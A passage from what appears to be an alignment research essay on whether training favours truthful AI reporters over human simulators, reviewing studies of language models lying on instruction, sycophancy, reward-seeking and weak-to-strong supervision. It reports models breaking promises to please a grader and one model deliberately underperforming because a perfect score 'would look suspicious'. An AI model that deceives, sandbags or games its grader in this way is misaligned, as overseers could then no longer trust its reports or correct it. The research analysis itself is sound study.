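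Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the problem of translating between different concepts. They further assume that every agent makes the best possible use of what it knows, which sets aside limits on computing power. The theorem therefore does not establish which reporter needs less computation. It shows that dishonest answers remain possible even where translation should be easy, while Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples concern worlds where translation is hard.

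### No truth to hold back

Part of what lying costs people is holding back the truth. The equivalent sum for the two reporters has no such part:

extra cost of simulating = cost of human-like inference − cost of translation

The simulator never reads the node that encodes the diamond's location, so it has no true answer to suppress. As *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains, a reporter like this gets hard questions wrong because it is unable to answer them, rather than unwilling. A system that read the node and then gave the opposite answer might face something like a liar's conflict, but training on correct answers doesn't reward this.

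The best-supported explanation for why people take longer to lie is that the true answer interferes with the lie. Their delay is therefore no reason to expect a human simulator to need more computation than a direct translator.

In experiments on lying, however, an honest person needs very little effort to translate what they know into an answer. Someone who is asked about breakfast already thinks in terms of breakfast, whereas a direct translator may have to combine millions of values to find out whether there is a diamond. A doctor explaining a scan is a closer comparison, because guessing what the patient already believes can take much less effort than putting the diagnosis into words the patient will understand.

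## What happens in language models that are told to lie

Experiments on language models told to lie come closest to measuring either reporter's computation. Some researchers looked at what happens inside the model during a single forward pass, and others counted the reasoning tokens it wrote before answering. These experiments don't test step 4 directly, because a model has to work out the right answers before it can reliably give wrong ones, whereas a human simulator can ignore the right answers.

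### Inside a single forward pass

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) reports an early experiment in which Llama 2 70B, a chat model from Meta, was asked whether easy statements about topics such as cities and animals were true. The prompt began with an instruction either to be honest or to lie. With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95% of the time when instructed to be honest, and often less than 5% of the time when instructed to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so to score below 5% the model must have been distinguishing true statements from false ones.

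The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs, with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, some of them were right only 10% of the time, which means they were still detecting the truth but with the sign reversed. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true, then negates the result around layers 19 to 23.

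Researchers copied the internal activity of five layers from honest runs into lying runs, which raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. They also tried copying only 46 attention heads, fewer than 1% of the model's total. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and copying these 46 produced 83% correct answers.

Newer and much smaller models go through the same two stages. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured the average difference in the network's activity between true and false statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. This difference can be pictured as an arrow, with one arrow for when the model is honest and another for when it lies. In the early layers, the two arrows point the same way. They start to diverge at about layer 9, and by the late layers they point in nearly opposite directions. The cosine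 of the angle between them falls from about 1, through 0, to nearly −1.

This turn also appears in a task that doesn't involve lying. Yang and colleagues asked the model whether an object was to someone's left or right. The prompt contained the answer for one person, but the model had to work out the view of another person in a different position. The arrow separating "left" from "right" turned in much the same way. The turn may therefore be a general way of converting one answer into another. People seem to need a similar step when they reverse a true answer, even if they aren't deceiving anyone.

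When the model gave a wrong answer because it didn't know the right one, the researchers found no such clean turn. A human simulator might not show one either.

### Rehearsing a lie

The prompt to a chat model ends with a few template tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. They have no content of their own, but the network still runs all its layers on each one. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses this computation to prepare lies.

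Researchers have studied models that are told to lie using the logit lens, a method that treats the activity in a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and converts it into a predicted word. In one example, they told the model to lie about the capital of Australia. At the question mark, the late layers predicted "Canberra", the correct answer. Two tokens later, their predictions shifted among "Sydney", "Perth" and "New York". The model finally answered "Melbourne".

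The model "rehearses" true answers as well as lies before giving them, so rehearsal alone is not the extra step in lying, even though it looks like a person trying out excuses. Huan and colleagues found better evidence of an extra step by switching off parts of the network at the template tokens, a few layers at a time. Switching off the units that process each token separately, in roughly the first 15 layers, often made a lying model tell the truth but had little effect on a model that was already truthful. Lying seems to depend on computation at these tokens that a simple true answer doesn't need.

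The researchers also searched for the attention heads that contributed most to lying. They built up a set of heads to silence, each time adding the one that reduced lying the most. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads cut lying to the level of ordinary error. The test used only questions that the model normally got wrong less than 10% of the time and lied about more than 90% of the time when told to. They found a similar structure in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, though in later layers.

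### Extra steps without extra time

A single-token lie takes no longer to produce than a single-token truth, because the extra steps happen in layers that would have run anyway, on template tokens that are present in both cases. Similarly, on an assembly line that moves at a fixed speed, fitting an extra part doesn't delay a car if a worker is free to do it.

Huan and colleagues write that models "steal compute" at the template tokens in order to lie. That would be a burden if it took computation that another task needed. But switching off the same units barely affected true answers, so the network seems to have had spare computation for questions this easy.

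If the network needed nearly all its layers to find the right answer to a harder question, it would have few left in which to reverse it, so it might fail to lie rather than lie slowly. Campbell and colleagues did find that their prompts worked poorly on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, which have fewer layers than the 70B version. But Llama 3.1 8B has as many layers as the 7B model and lies readily, so a shortage of layers is probably not the main reason. Smaller and older models may simply be worse at following odd instructions.

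Within a forward pass, step 4 could be true only in the sense that lying uses more of a fixed amount of computation. There is no sign yet that this hurts the network's performance on simple questions.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A sycophantic model, which agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, resembles a human simulator more than an instructed liar does, because it gives the answer a person believes. It might find the right answer and then override it, as a liar does. Or the user's opinion might lead it straight to the wrong answer, without that extra step.

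In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added sentences like "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B began to favor the user's answer at about layer 19. The researchers describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but their measurements don't fit that description well, because the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer when the opinion was in the prompt.

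Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a likely reason. They copied activity, one layer at a time, from runs where the user gave no opinion into runs where the user gave one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to affect the final token at about layer 12, but the model did not start retrieving its answer until layer 17. By then the opinion had redirected the attention heads that normally retrieve the correct option, and they retrieved the user's option instead. The model therefore performed one retrieval whether or not the user gave an opinion. Silencing a few of the early heads that carry the opinion removed most of the agreement and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary questions.

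When the user only asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, a different set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted a new one. This is more like a human lie, perhaps because the user hasn't offered an alternative for the model to retrieve.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that some attention heads in sycophantic models carry a signal that the user is wrong, but the models override it and agree. Across twelve open models, a median of 67% of the heads that responded most strongly to a user's mistake were also among those that best distinguished true statements from false ones. In seven of these models, some of the same heads were also among the most active when the model lied on instruction. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts stayed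 at about 70%.

Both accounts could be correct. Someone may be sure that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia but be unable to name the right city, and a network could detect a mistake without retrieving the right answer. Even then, agreeing wouldn't necessarily take more computation than objecting, because the network detects the mistake in both cases.

These experiments also make the simulator's task unusually easy, because the user states the belief and the model only has to repeat it. The models also seem to have taken little account of who the user was. When Wang and colleagues had the user claim to be a beginner or an expert, the rate of agreement changed by no more than 4.4% in any model, and internal activity for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped. A simulator that had to infer a silent supervisor's belief from camera footage would have to work out much more.

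### Counting reasoning tokens

A model that writes out its reasoning can use more computation on some answers than on others. Morales and colleagues tested whether lying makes models reason for longer. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and two smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

Each model answered 210 multiple-choice questions with four options. The questions asked it to apply a stated rule, answer a factual question, or say what a person ought to do. The model had to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter", someone who speaks without caring whether what they say is true. The final data contained 11 to 20 answers per model to each question in each role. The models chose the right answer at least 99.9% of the time as truth-tellers and a wrong one 96% to 98% of the time as liars. The researchers excluded the answers that didn't fit these two roles.

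| Model | Truth-teller's tokens compared with the liar's | Truth-teller's tokens compared with the truth-indifferent role's | Correct answers in the truth-indifferent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

Gemma used about 11% more tokens to lie than to tell the truth, GPT-OSS used twice as many, and Qwen used three times as many. In the studies that Verschuere and colleagues collected, people took about 18% longer to lie. Gemma's figure covers only answers where it wrote out reasoning. It skipped reasoning in 28.4% of its answers when telling the truth but only 5.8% when lying, so the real gap was wider.

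These results are what we would expect from step 4, but the truth-indifferent role complicates them. Morales and colleagues included this role as a control and predicted that it would take the fewest tokens, because someone who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to find it or hold it back. Instead, it took more tokens than telling the truth in all three models. It took about as many as lying in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29% more than lying in Qwen.

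### Why the liars wrote more

The researchers offer several explanations for why models told to lie use more tokens. One is that the models have to find the true answer and then suppress it. Some of the written reasoning follows this pattern. The model identifies the correct option, rules it out because a liar can't choose it, and picks another. This resembles the best-supported explanation for why people take longer to lie. But the researchers picked these examples by hand and didn't count how often the pattern occurred.

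The models may also have needed tokens to choose which lie to tell. Each question had one correct option and three false ones, and the models sometimes compared the false ones before deciding. The students who lied about coloured squares also slowed down when they had two possible lies instead of one. Questions with only two options would remove this choice, because only one option would be false.

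Another possibility is that the models were working out what their odd role required. In the liar role, Qwen's reasoning covered whether it had to lie about the answer or whether the role was just for show. The truth-indifferent role was even more confusing because the prompt also told the models to think carefully. Such confusion might cause hesitation even if producing the answer wasn't hard.

Finally, the models may have been resisting the instruction to lie, since developers train chat models to be honest. Qwen sometimes generated text about whether the role was a test of its safety rules.

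Confusion about the role and resistance to it fit the failed prediction best, because either would add tokens in both untruthful roles. Suppressing the truth should add tokens only in the lying role, provided that models in the truth-indifferent role really were indifferent. Gemma doesn't seem to have been indifferent, because it gave the correct answer only 11.9% of the time in that role, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. It must often have identified the correct option and avoided it, so its behavior in that role was too close to lying to rule out suppression. Suppression is harder to support as an explanation for GPT-OSS, which usually gave the correct answer in the truth-indifferent role but still wrote about twice as much as it did when telling the truth.

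Gemma's answers to different kinds of question are also slight evidence against suppression. When told to lie, Gemma wrote 22.7% more on questions about applying a rule, but showed no significant difference on questions about facts, which generally took fewer steps of reasoning. If suppressing the truth took a fixed number of tokens, the increase should have been most noticeable on the factual questions, where there was less other reasoning.

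The study lacks a role that is as odd as the liar's but involves no lying, such as naming the option that comes after the correct one. If that role took as many tokens as lying, the extra tokens would have little to do with falsehood.

Few of the examples show a model reasoning about a listener. Qwen once reasoned that a plausible wrong answer would make a better lie, but the task gave it no reason to consider plausibility, because there was nobody to convince. So the study offers little evidence about whether predicting what a supervisor would believe takes many tokens.

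Morales and colleagues also mention a later analysis by Taylor and Bergen, who found longer reasoning when four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, misrepresented their own actions without anyone telling them to. An odd role can't explain that result, but a difficult situation might make a model both reason for longer and misreport what it did, so the deception itself may not have required the extra tokens.

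### Do reasoning tokens work like response times?

Reasoning tokens are a good counterpart to human response times only if the two rise and fall together, and on many reasoning problems they do. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes work by de Varda and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more reasoning tokens on problems that took people longer. The average correlation within a task was 0.57, and the correlation across the averages for seven tasks was 0.97.

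Hu and Wang tested two sizes of GPT-OSS on six tasks, including arithmetic and logic puzzles. Within each task, the correlation between the models' token counts and people's response times was between 0.24 and 0.91. Having to carry a digit slowed people down when a sum was in numerals but had no clear effect when it was in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same pattern.

Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), researchers asked people and models to choose the better explanation. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts tracked people's response times even after the researchers controlled for question length. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, reports no general match between the two, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about the items that slowed people down.

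None of these tasks involved lying. They also varied the difficulty of the questions, whereas Morales and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied the instructions. Even if a model writes more when a sum is harder, it could write more when told to lie for reasons that have no human counterpart, such as suspecting that it is being tested for safety. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation decisions, makes the related point that people and models can spend effort in similar ways but reach their answers by different processes.

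Training also affects how much a model writes. Hu and Wang found that GPT-OSS's reasoning-effort setting changed its token counts only modestly, and they conclude that the model had mostly learned during training how much to write about each kind of problem. They also cite a study of models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. These models still produced long reasoning, but the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Long reasoning may therefore reflect what a model has learned to write in such cases rather than what the answer required.

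Token counts are also becoming a weaker measure of how much work a model does, because newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

### Does more reasoning make models more honest?

If lying takes extra reasoning, a model that has to answer at once should find it harder to deceive. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite in their dilemmas, where honesty meant losing something such as a raise. They made models choose either immediately or after writing up to 64 sentences of reasoning. Models that answered immediately already favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally helped more. (In Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model built to reason, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.)

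The researchers contrast this with experiments by Capraro and colleagues in which people became more honest under time pressure, although other studies of people's first impulses have had mixed results. Some of the models' immediate answers were deceptive, and the honest answer appeared only after reasoning. Honesty took more tokens in those cases, which is a problem for the claim that the truthful answer always takes less computation.

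Other results are more favourable to that claim. In dilemmas where reasoning had changed the answer, the researchers stopped the model after each sentence to see what it would choose. Honest answers appeared earlier in the reasoning than deceptive ones, and the model settled on them sooner. Often the instruction to deliberate alone changed the answer to the honest one, before the model had written anything.

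The models also reached their decisions long before they stopped writing, which is another problem with using token counts as a counterpart to response time. A person's response time ends with the answer, but a model's token count can include many sentences written after it has in effect decided.

The reasoning before a deceptive choice didn't read like a plan to lie. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from a sample of Gemma's reasoning and had Gemini predict what Gemma chose. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when Gemma had chosen to be honest, but only 53% of the time when it had chosen to deceive, which is close to chance. Most of the reasoning was a balanced list of pros and cons. In a rougher test with three models, predictions of deceptive choices were more accurate, at 70% to 81%, but still less accurate than predictions of honest ones.

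### Stable answers and cheap answers

Yuan and colleagues call honesty the models' stable default because deceptive choices flipped more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded a dilemma or sampled an answer again. But some of that difference arises because honest answers were more common.

Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas twice and chooses honesty in 80 of them each time. For the total to stay at 80, as many answers must change from deceptive to honest as from honest to deceptive. If eight change in each direction, that is 40% of the 20 deceptive answers but only 10% of the 80 honest ones. In general,

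flip rate of deceptive answers ÷ flip rate of honest answers = share of honest answers ÷ share of deceptive answers

which here is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. So deceptive answers would appear four times as fragile even if the model were just choosing at random with an 80% preference for honesty. This would make honesty the default in the sense of what training in fact produces, without showing that it is more stable.

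Another of their tests avoids this problem by comparing equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers. The researchers took the network's internal states just before two answers, either both honest or both deceptive, and moved gradually from one state to the other. Gemma 3 12B kept giving the same answer along all 192 paths between honest answers, but along only 161 of the 192 paths between deceptive ones. Qwen 3 4B showed no difference until the researchers added noise, and then only a small one. The difference in stability between honest and deceptive answers may therefore vary by model.

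Even a very stable answer can take a lot of work to produce. Someone who has checked a long sum three times is hard to talk out of the result because of that work. A glib excuse takes almost no effort and may fail at the first question.

Honest answers may be stable because of how the models were trained. The models given these dilemmas had all been trained further to follow instructions, and Yuan and colleagues leave open whether this training makes deceptive answers fragile. Their models were also recommending a course of action, not deceiving anyone themselves. The models that played liars had been instructed to lie, usually after training that favoured honesty. A human simulator would instead develop by learning to give the answers its supervisor believes, and it would have no honest habit to overcome.

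## Whether training favours the truthful reporter

Language models told to lie often write longer reasoning than models told to be truthful. Even if a human simulator also needed extra reasoning for every question, training could still produce one unless developers penalised the extra reasoning. Step 5, which says that training favours the answer needing less computation, therefore depends on what developers penalise.

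### What training penalises

Training penalises every departure from the supervisor's label, whether or not the label is true. A network that learns from labelled answers usually gives each possible answer a probability. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled answer, measured in nats. The penalty is about 0.01 nats if that probability was 99%, and about 3 nats if it was 5%. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the penalty.

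The length of a reporter's description affects training at most indirectly. The network has the same number of weights however long the reporter's translation rule is. Developers often add a small penalty for large weights, and training may find simple methods sooner than complicated ones, but they don't add a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe the reporter.

Even a strict preference for short descriptions might not favour the honest reporter. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to Christiano's posts, considers a system whose world model already includes people. That model should contain a lot of information about language, which an honest reporter could reuse instead of storing its own. But if the system models people as networks of neurons, the information may be very hard to extract. If it models them at a higher level, biases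 included, the shortest way to reuse the model may be to copy the biases too. The supposedly honest reporter would then give the same answers as the simulator.

Training usually doesn't penalise running time. The network does the same amount of arithmetic in each forward pass whichever reporter it has learned. In reinforcement learning, however, where a model tries out answers and a grader scores them, developers can subtract a little from the score for every reasoning token. If they don't, long reasoning lowers a model's score only when it leads to worse answers or runs into a length limit.

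### Learning a skill and using it

A person telling unrehearsed lies has to make the effort for each one on the spot. For a network, most of the equivalent effort happens during training. Once it has learned to predict a supervisor's answers, doing so takes the same amount of computation per token as anything else it does.

The closer human comparison is therefore a practised lie. In some experiments, people rehearsed false answers until the delay in giving them nearly disappeared. Response times measured after rehearsal don't show how much work went into learning the answers. Networks are trained far more than those participants were, on whatever answers their supervisor labels as correct.

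Training could settle on the reporter that is easier to learn, even if the other would take less computation once learned. Each adjustment to the weights reduces the current penalty, so a method that is easy to reach from the network's starting point has an advantage. Similarly, many people never learn to touch type, although it is quicker than typing with two fingers, because two fingers work well enough from the first day.

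### How mistaken labels change the balance

The comparison so far assumes that every training label is true. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives two reasons why training on human answers might fail, one of which is that humans make predictable errors. If the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, a system that predicts the supervisor's answers gets a lower penalty than one that answers honestly.

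Suppose that 5% of the yes-or-no labels are wrong, and that the mistakes are predictable. For example, the supervisor might say that the diamond is safe every time someone has hacked the camera. A truthful reporter always favours the true answer, which matches the label 95% of the time. The best it can do is to give that answer a probability of 95%, so its average penalty is

−(0.95 × ln 0.95) − (0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.199 nats per answer

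A reporter that predicts the labels, including the wrong ones, with 99% confidence has a penalty of only

−ln 0.99 ≈ 0.010 nats per answer

The difference, calculated before rounding, is 0.188 nats. If developers also put a price on computation, the truthful reporter does better only if

price × extra computation of the label predictor > 0.188

If predicting the label takes 200 more reasoning tokens than reporting truthfully, for instance, the penalty must exceed about 0.00094 nats per token to favour the truthful reporter. If both reporters answer in one forward pass, a penalty on extra computation cannot favour either one. If the truthful reporter needs more computation, which is possible when translation is hard, the penalty adds to its disadvantage.

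Better labels reduce the label predictor's advantage, but less than proportionally. When 1% of labels are wrong instead of 5%, the advantage falls to 0.046 nats, so removing four-fifths of the errors removes about three-quarters of it.

Random errors have a very different effect. If the supervisor presses the wrong key 5% of the time for no particular reason, neither reporter can tell which labels are wrong:

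| Errors in the labels | Truthful reporter | Label predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, predictable | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| 5%, random | 0.199 | 0.199 |

When the errors are random, the truthful reporter and the label predictor both do best by giving the true answer a 95% probability. A label predictor that kept its 99% confidence would do worse, with a loss of 0.240 nats. Even a small penalty on computation could therefore decide which reporter training favours. The percentage of wrong labels matters less than whether the network can predict them.

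The number of labels also matters. Suppose that training did favour short descriptions, and that the truthful reporter's description were 9,000 bits shorter than the label predictor's. That advantage counts only once, but the penalty for errors applies to every answer. With predictable errors, the penalties differ by 0.188 nats (0.272 bits) per answer, so the label predictor would make up the 9,000 bits after about 33,000 answers.

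The label predictor needn't be a complete human simulator. A network could report the truth on most questions but learn to answer "yes" whenever the camera has been hacked. It would match the labels without any human-like reasoning about the footage, but it would be wrong in the one situation where the owners most need the truth.

### Students of weaker supervisors

These figures show what training rewards, but networks don't always find the answer with the lowest penalty. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether strong models copy the mistakes of weak ones. They trained small models from the GPT-4 family on true labels, then trained larger models using only the small models' predictions as labels. The small model stands in for a human supervisor, and the larger model, called the student, for an AI system that knows more.

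The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (same student trained on true labels − supervisor)

In one image-recognition test, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%. A student trained on the supervisor's labels reached 60.7%, and the same student trained on true labels reached 63.7%. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have scored 56.6%. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, or about 58% of the gap.

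Students beat their supervisors in nearly every test, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethical questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. They usually recovered only about 10% on the most practical task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which is a step in training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

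The students did copy some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100, a student that always answers correctly will agree with it on exactly 70. The students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that. (Some of the shared mistakes may be ones the student would have made anyway, because both models found the same questions hard.)

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because larger models have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get. The result gives reason to hope that truthful answers will come more easily to more capable systems. But running time doesn't explain it, because on the language tasks a student only had to choose between two labels, so copying a mistake took no longer than answering correctly.

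Longer training, however, often made students less accurate when they were much larger than their supervisors. Their accuracy rose at first, then fell well before they had seen all the training examples once. Stopping each run at its most accurate point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap when predicting people's preferences, and about 15 points more on the language tasks. Developers can't do this because finding that point requires the true labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly.

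### Mistakes that are easy to predict

The supervisors' mistakes in these tests may have been unusually hard to learn. A large model is unlikely to have learned which questions a small model gets wrong, whereas a future system will have learned a great deal about which questions people get wrong. Burns and colleagues regard this as an important difference between their set-up and human supervision, so they also tried mistakes that the large models could predict more easily.

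One test used the internal activity of a mid-sized model as it read science questions. The supervisor was a simple classifier that received only part of this activity, while the student received all of it. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's method exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels, which is consistent with the calculation for random errors.

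They got similar results by choosing which labels to make wrong. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, an easy pattern to spot, students learned to copy the mistakes much faster than when the mistakes came from a weak model. With random mistakes, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's answer and asking what the student thought. The student could match every label by reading that sentence. Students recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original questions. Copying an answer from the prompt is much easier than working out what the supervisor would think when the prompt doesn't say. But the test shows that knowing the truth from earlier training does little to stop a network from learning to give the supervisor's answer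 once that answer is just as easy to find.

### Why students leave mistakes uncopied

Later papers have tried to explain why students don't copy everything. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into differences in what the two models can represent, penalties that keep the student's solution simple, and stopping training early. It also studies the effect of the number of examples the teacher labels when both models can represent exactly the same things and training runs to completion. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training a strong model for too long on weak labels. None of these explanations involves a truthful answer taking less computation to produce.

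Another line of theory, which Charikar and colleagues began in 2024, connects a student's improvement to how far it disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic inequality as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term. In a hypothetical case where the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.08 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.14. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the misfit is zero and the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

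A student that disagrees with its teacher at random will have a large ε, so the inequality doesn't mean that any disagreement is an improvement. According to the same paper, ε is zero in the ideal case where the student's predictions match an average over the teachers that could have produced it. Averaging removes mistakes peculiar to one teacher but keeps those that all of them make. In the stolen diamond example, every human viewer would believe the faked footage, so averaging would keep that mistake.

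The paper also points out that such analyses often assume the student can represent the true answer, and don't explain why a larger student usually does better. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a related theory in which students improve on their teachers when they can't fit the teachers' mistakes, but objects that such abstract results usually don't guarantee that ordinary training will produce this improvement.

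*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that two equally accurate supervisors can help the same student by very different amounts. The student picks up only some of a supervisor's mistakes, so ranking supervisors by accuracy can put the wrong one first. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors with systematic biases, such as those tied to demographic groups, and suggests retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident.

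These papers deal mainly with mathematical models much simpler than a language model, but they support the same conclusion as the experiments, that the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes matters at least as much as their number.

### Learning what the grader wants

Burns and colleagues trained models to match labels. Reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to learn what its grader rewards, and a model that learns this can get high scores even when the grader rewards the wrong thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeker has to represent its grader, whereas a human simulator can reason like its supervisor without representing the supervisor. If the need for extra modelling kept networks from learning a strategy, reward-seeking should be rare.

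A reward-seeker behaves just like a model that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained these beliefs into the copies because a model that reads them in a prompt may suspect a test and answer accordingly.

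They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
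|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. It was honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it had also learned that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and left the grader out, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the training run.

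Models sometimes wrote openly about their graders. In one example, hand-picked by the researchers, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. The researchers also cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That model reasoned about what an observer would believe, much as a human liar might.

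This is strong evidence against the idea that having to model the grader stops training from producing a strategy. It is weaker evidence about what an AI system would report about a stolen diamond, because the task tested whether models would keep a promise, not whether they would reveal hidden knowledge. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. Since all the o3 versions came from one run, the results can't show whether a penalty on long reasoning would have changed the trend.

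Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. After such training, the open model GPT-OSS-120B shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before.

The pattern may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project, not a full-scale study, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always makes models more attentive to their graders. Differences in the amount or variety of training could explain the result.

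### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Variety in the training tasks matters because some strategies work in only one kind of task, while others work in nearly all of them. Suppose a training run makes 10,000 updates to the weights. A trick that works in only one kind of task gets about 1,000 chances to be useful if there are 10 kinds, but only about 10 chances if there are 1,000 kinds. A general strategy such as "work out what the grader wants" gets 10,000 chances in both cases.

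Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework that divides the change in a trait's frequency during reinforcement learning among the training pressures that cause it. Researchers could measure these pressures to test arguments like the one about variety, which so far rest mostly on qualitative reasoning.

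*Physics of RL*, a post, describes a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can take over even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The less likely it is at the start, the more varied the training must be. The post presents this as a hypothesis about real training, and a toy model can't establish more than that.

Telling the truth, like predicting the grader, is a strategy that works across many kinds of task. If graders reward only true answers, training on more varied tasks should help a truthful reporter as much as one that predicts the grader. But if graders make different mistakes in each kind of task, a reporter that models the grader can adapt to them, while a truthful reporter loses a little reward each time. Adding more kinds of task is a standard way to stop a network from learning the wrong thing, but it could further favour predicting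 the grader over telling the truth if each new grader makes different mistakes.

There is one argument that reinforcement learning favours systems that do less unnecessary work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares models that pursue whatever training selects for with schemers, which do so only as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer needs additional reasoning to stop cooperating when cooperation no longer serves its goal. If the schemer never uses that reasoning during training, the reasoning might gradually disappear. Training would then, in effect, favour less computation without anyone having designed it to.

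It gives the truthful reporter no clear advantage, though. A human simulator uses its human-like reasoning on every training question, so that reasoning should not weaken from disuse. In a network that has begun to answer as a simulator, any ability to translate the system's own knowledge would be the part that goes unused.

### Whether the truth comes first

The best argument for expecting truthful reporters is based on pretraining rather than running time. Before a language model gets any labels from a supervisor, it learns to predict huge amounts of text. By then it may already have concepts such as "this code works" or "this statement is true". The supervisor's labels would then only need to show which of these concepts the supervisor is asking about. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this as the usual assumption behind the research on weak supervisors. After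 seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists among them expected something similar.

On this view, it is easier for training to produce a network that says what is true than one that says what its supervisor would say, mistakes included. The network would therefore learn to answer truthfully first, much as the truth usually comes to a person's mind before a lie does.

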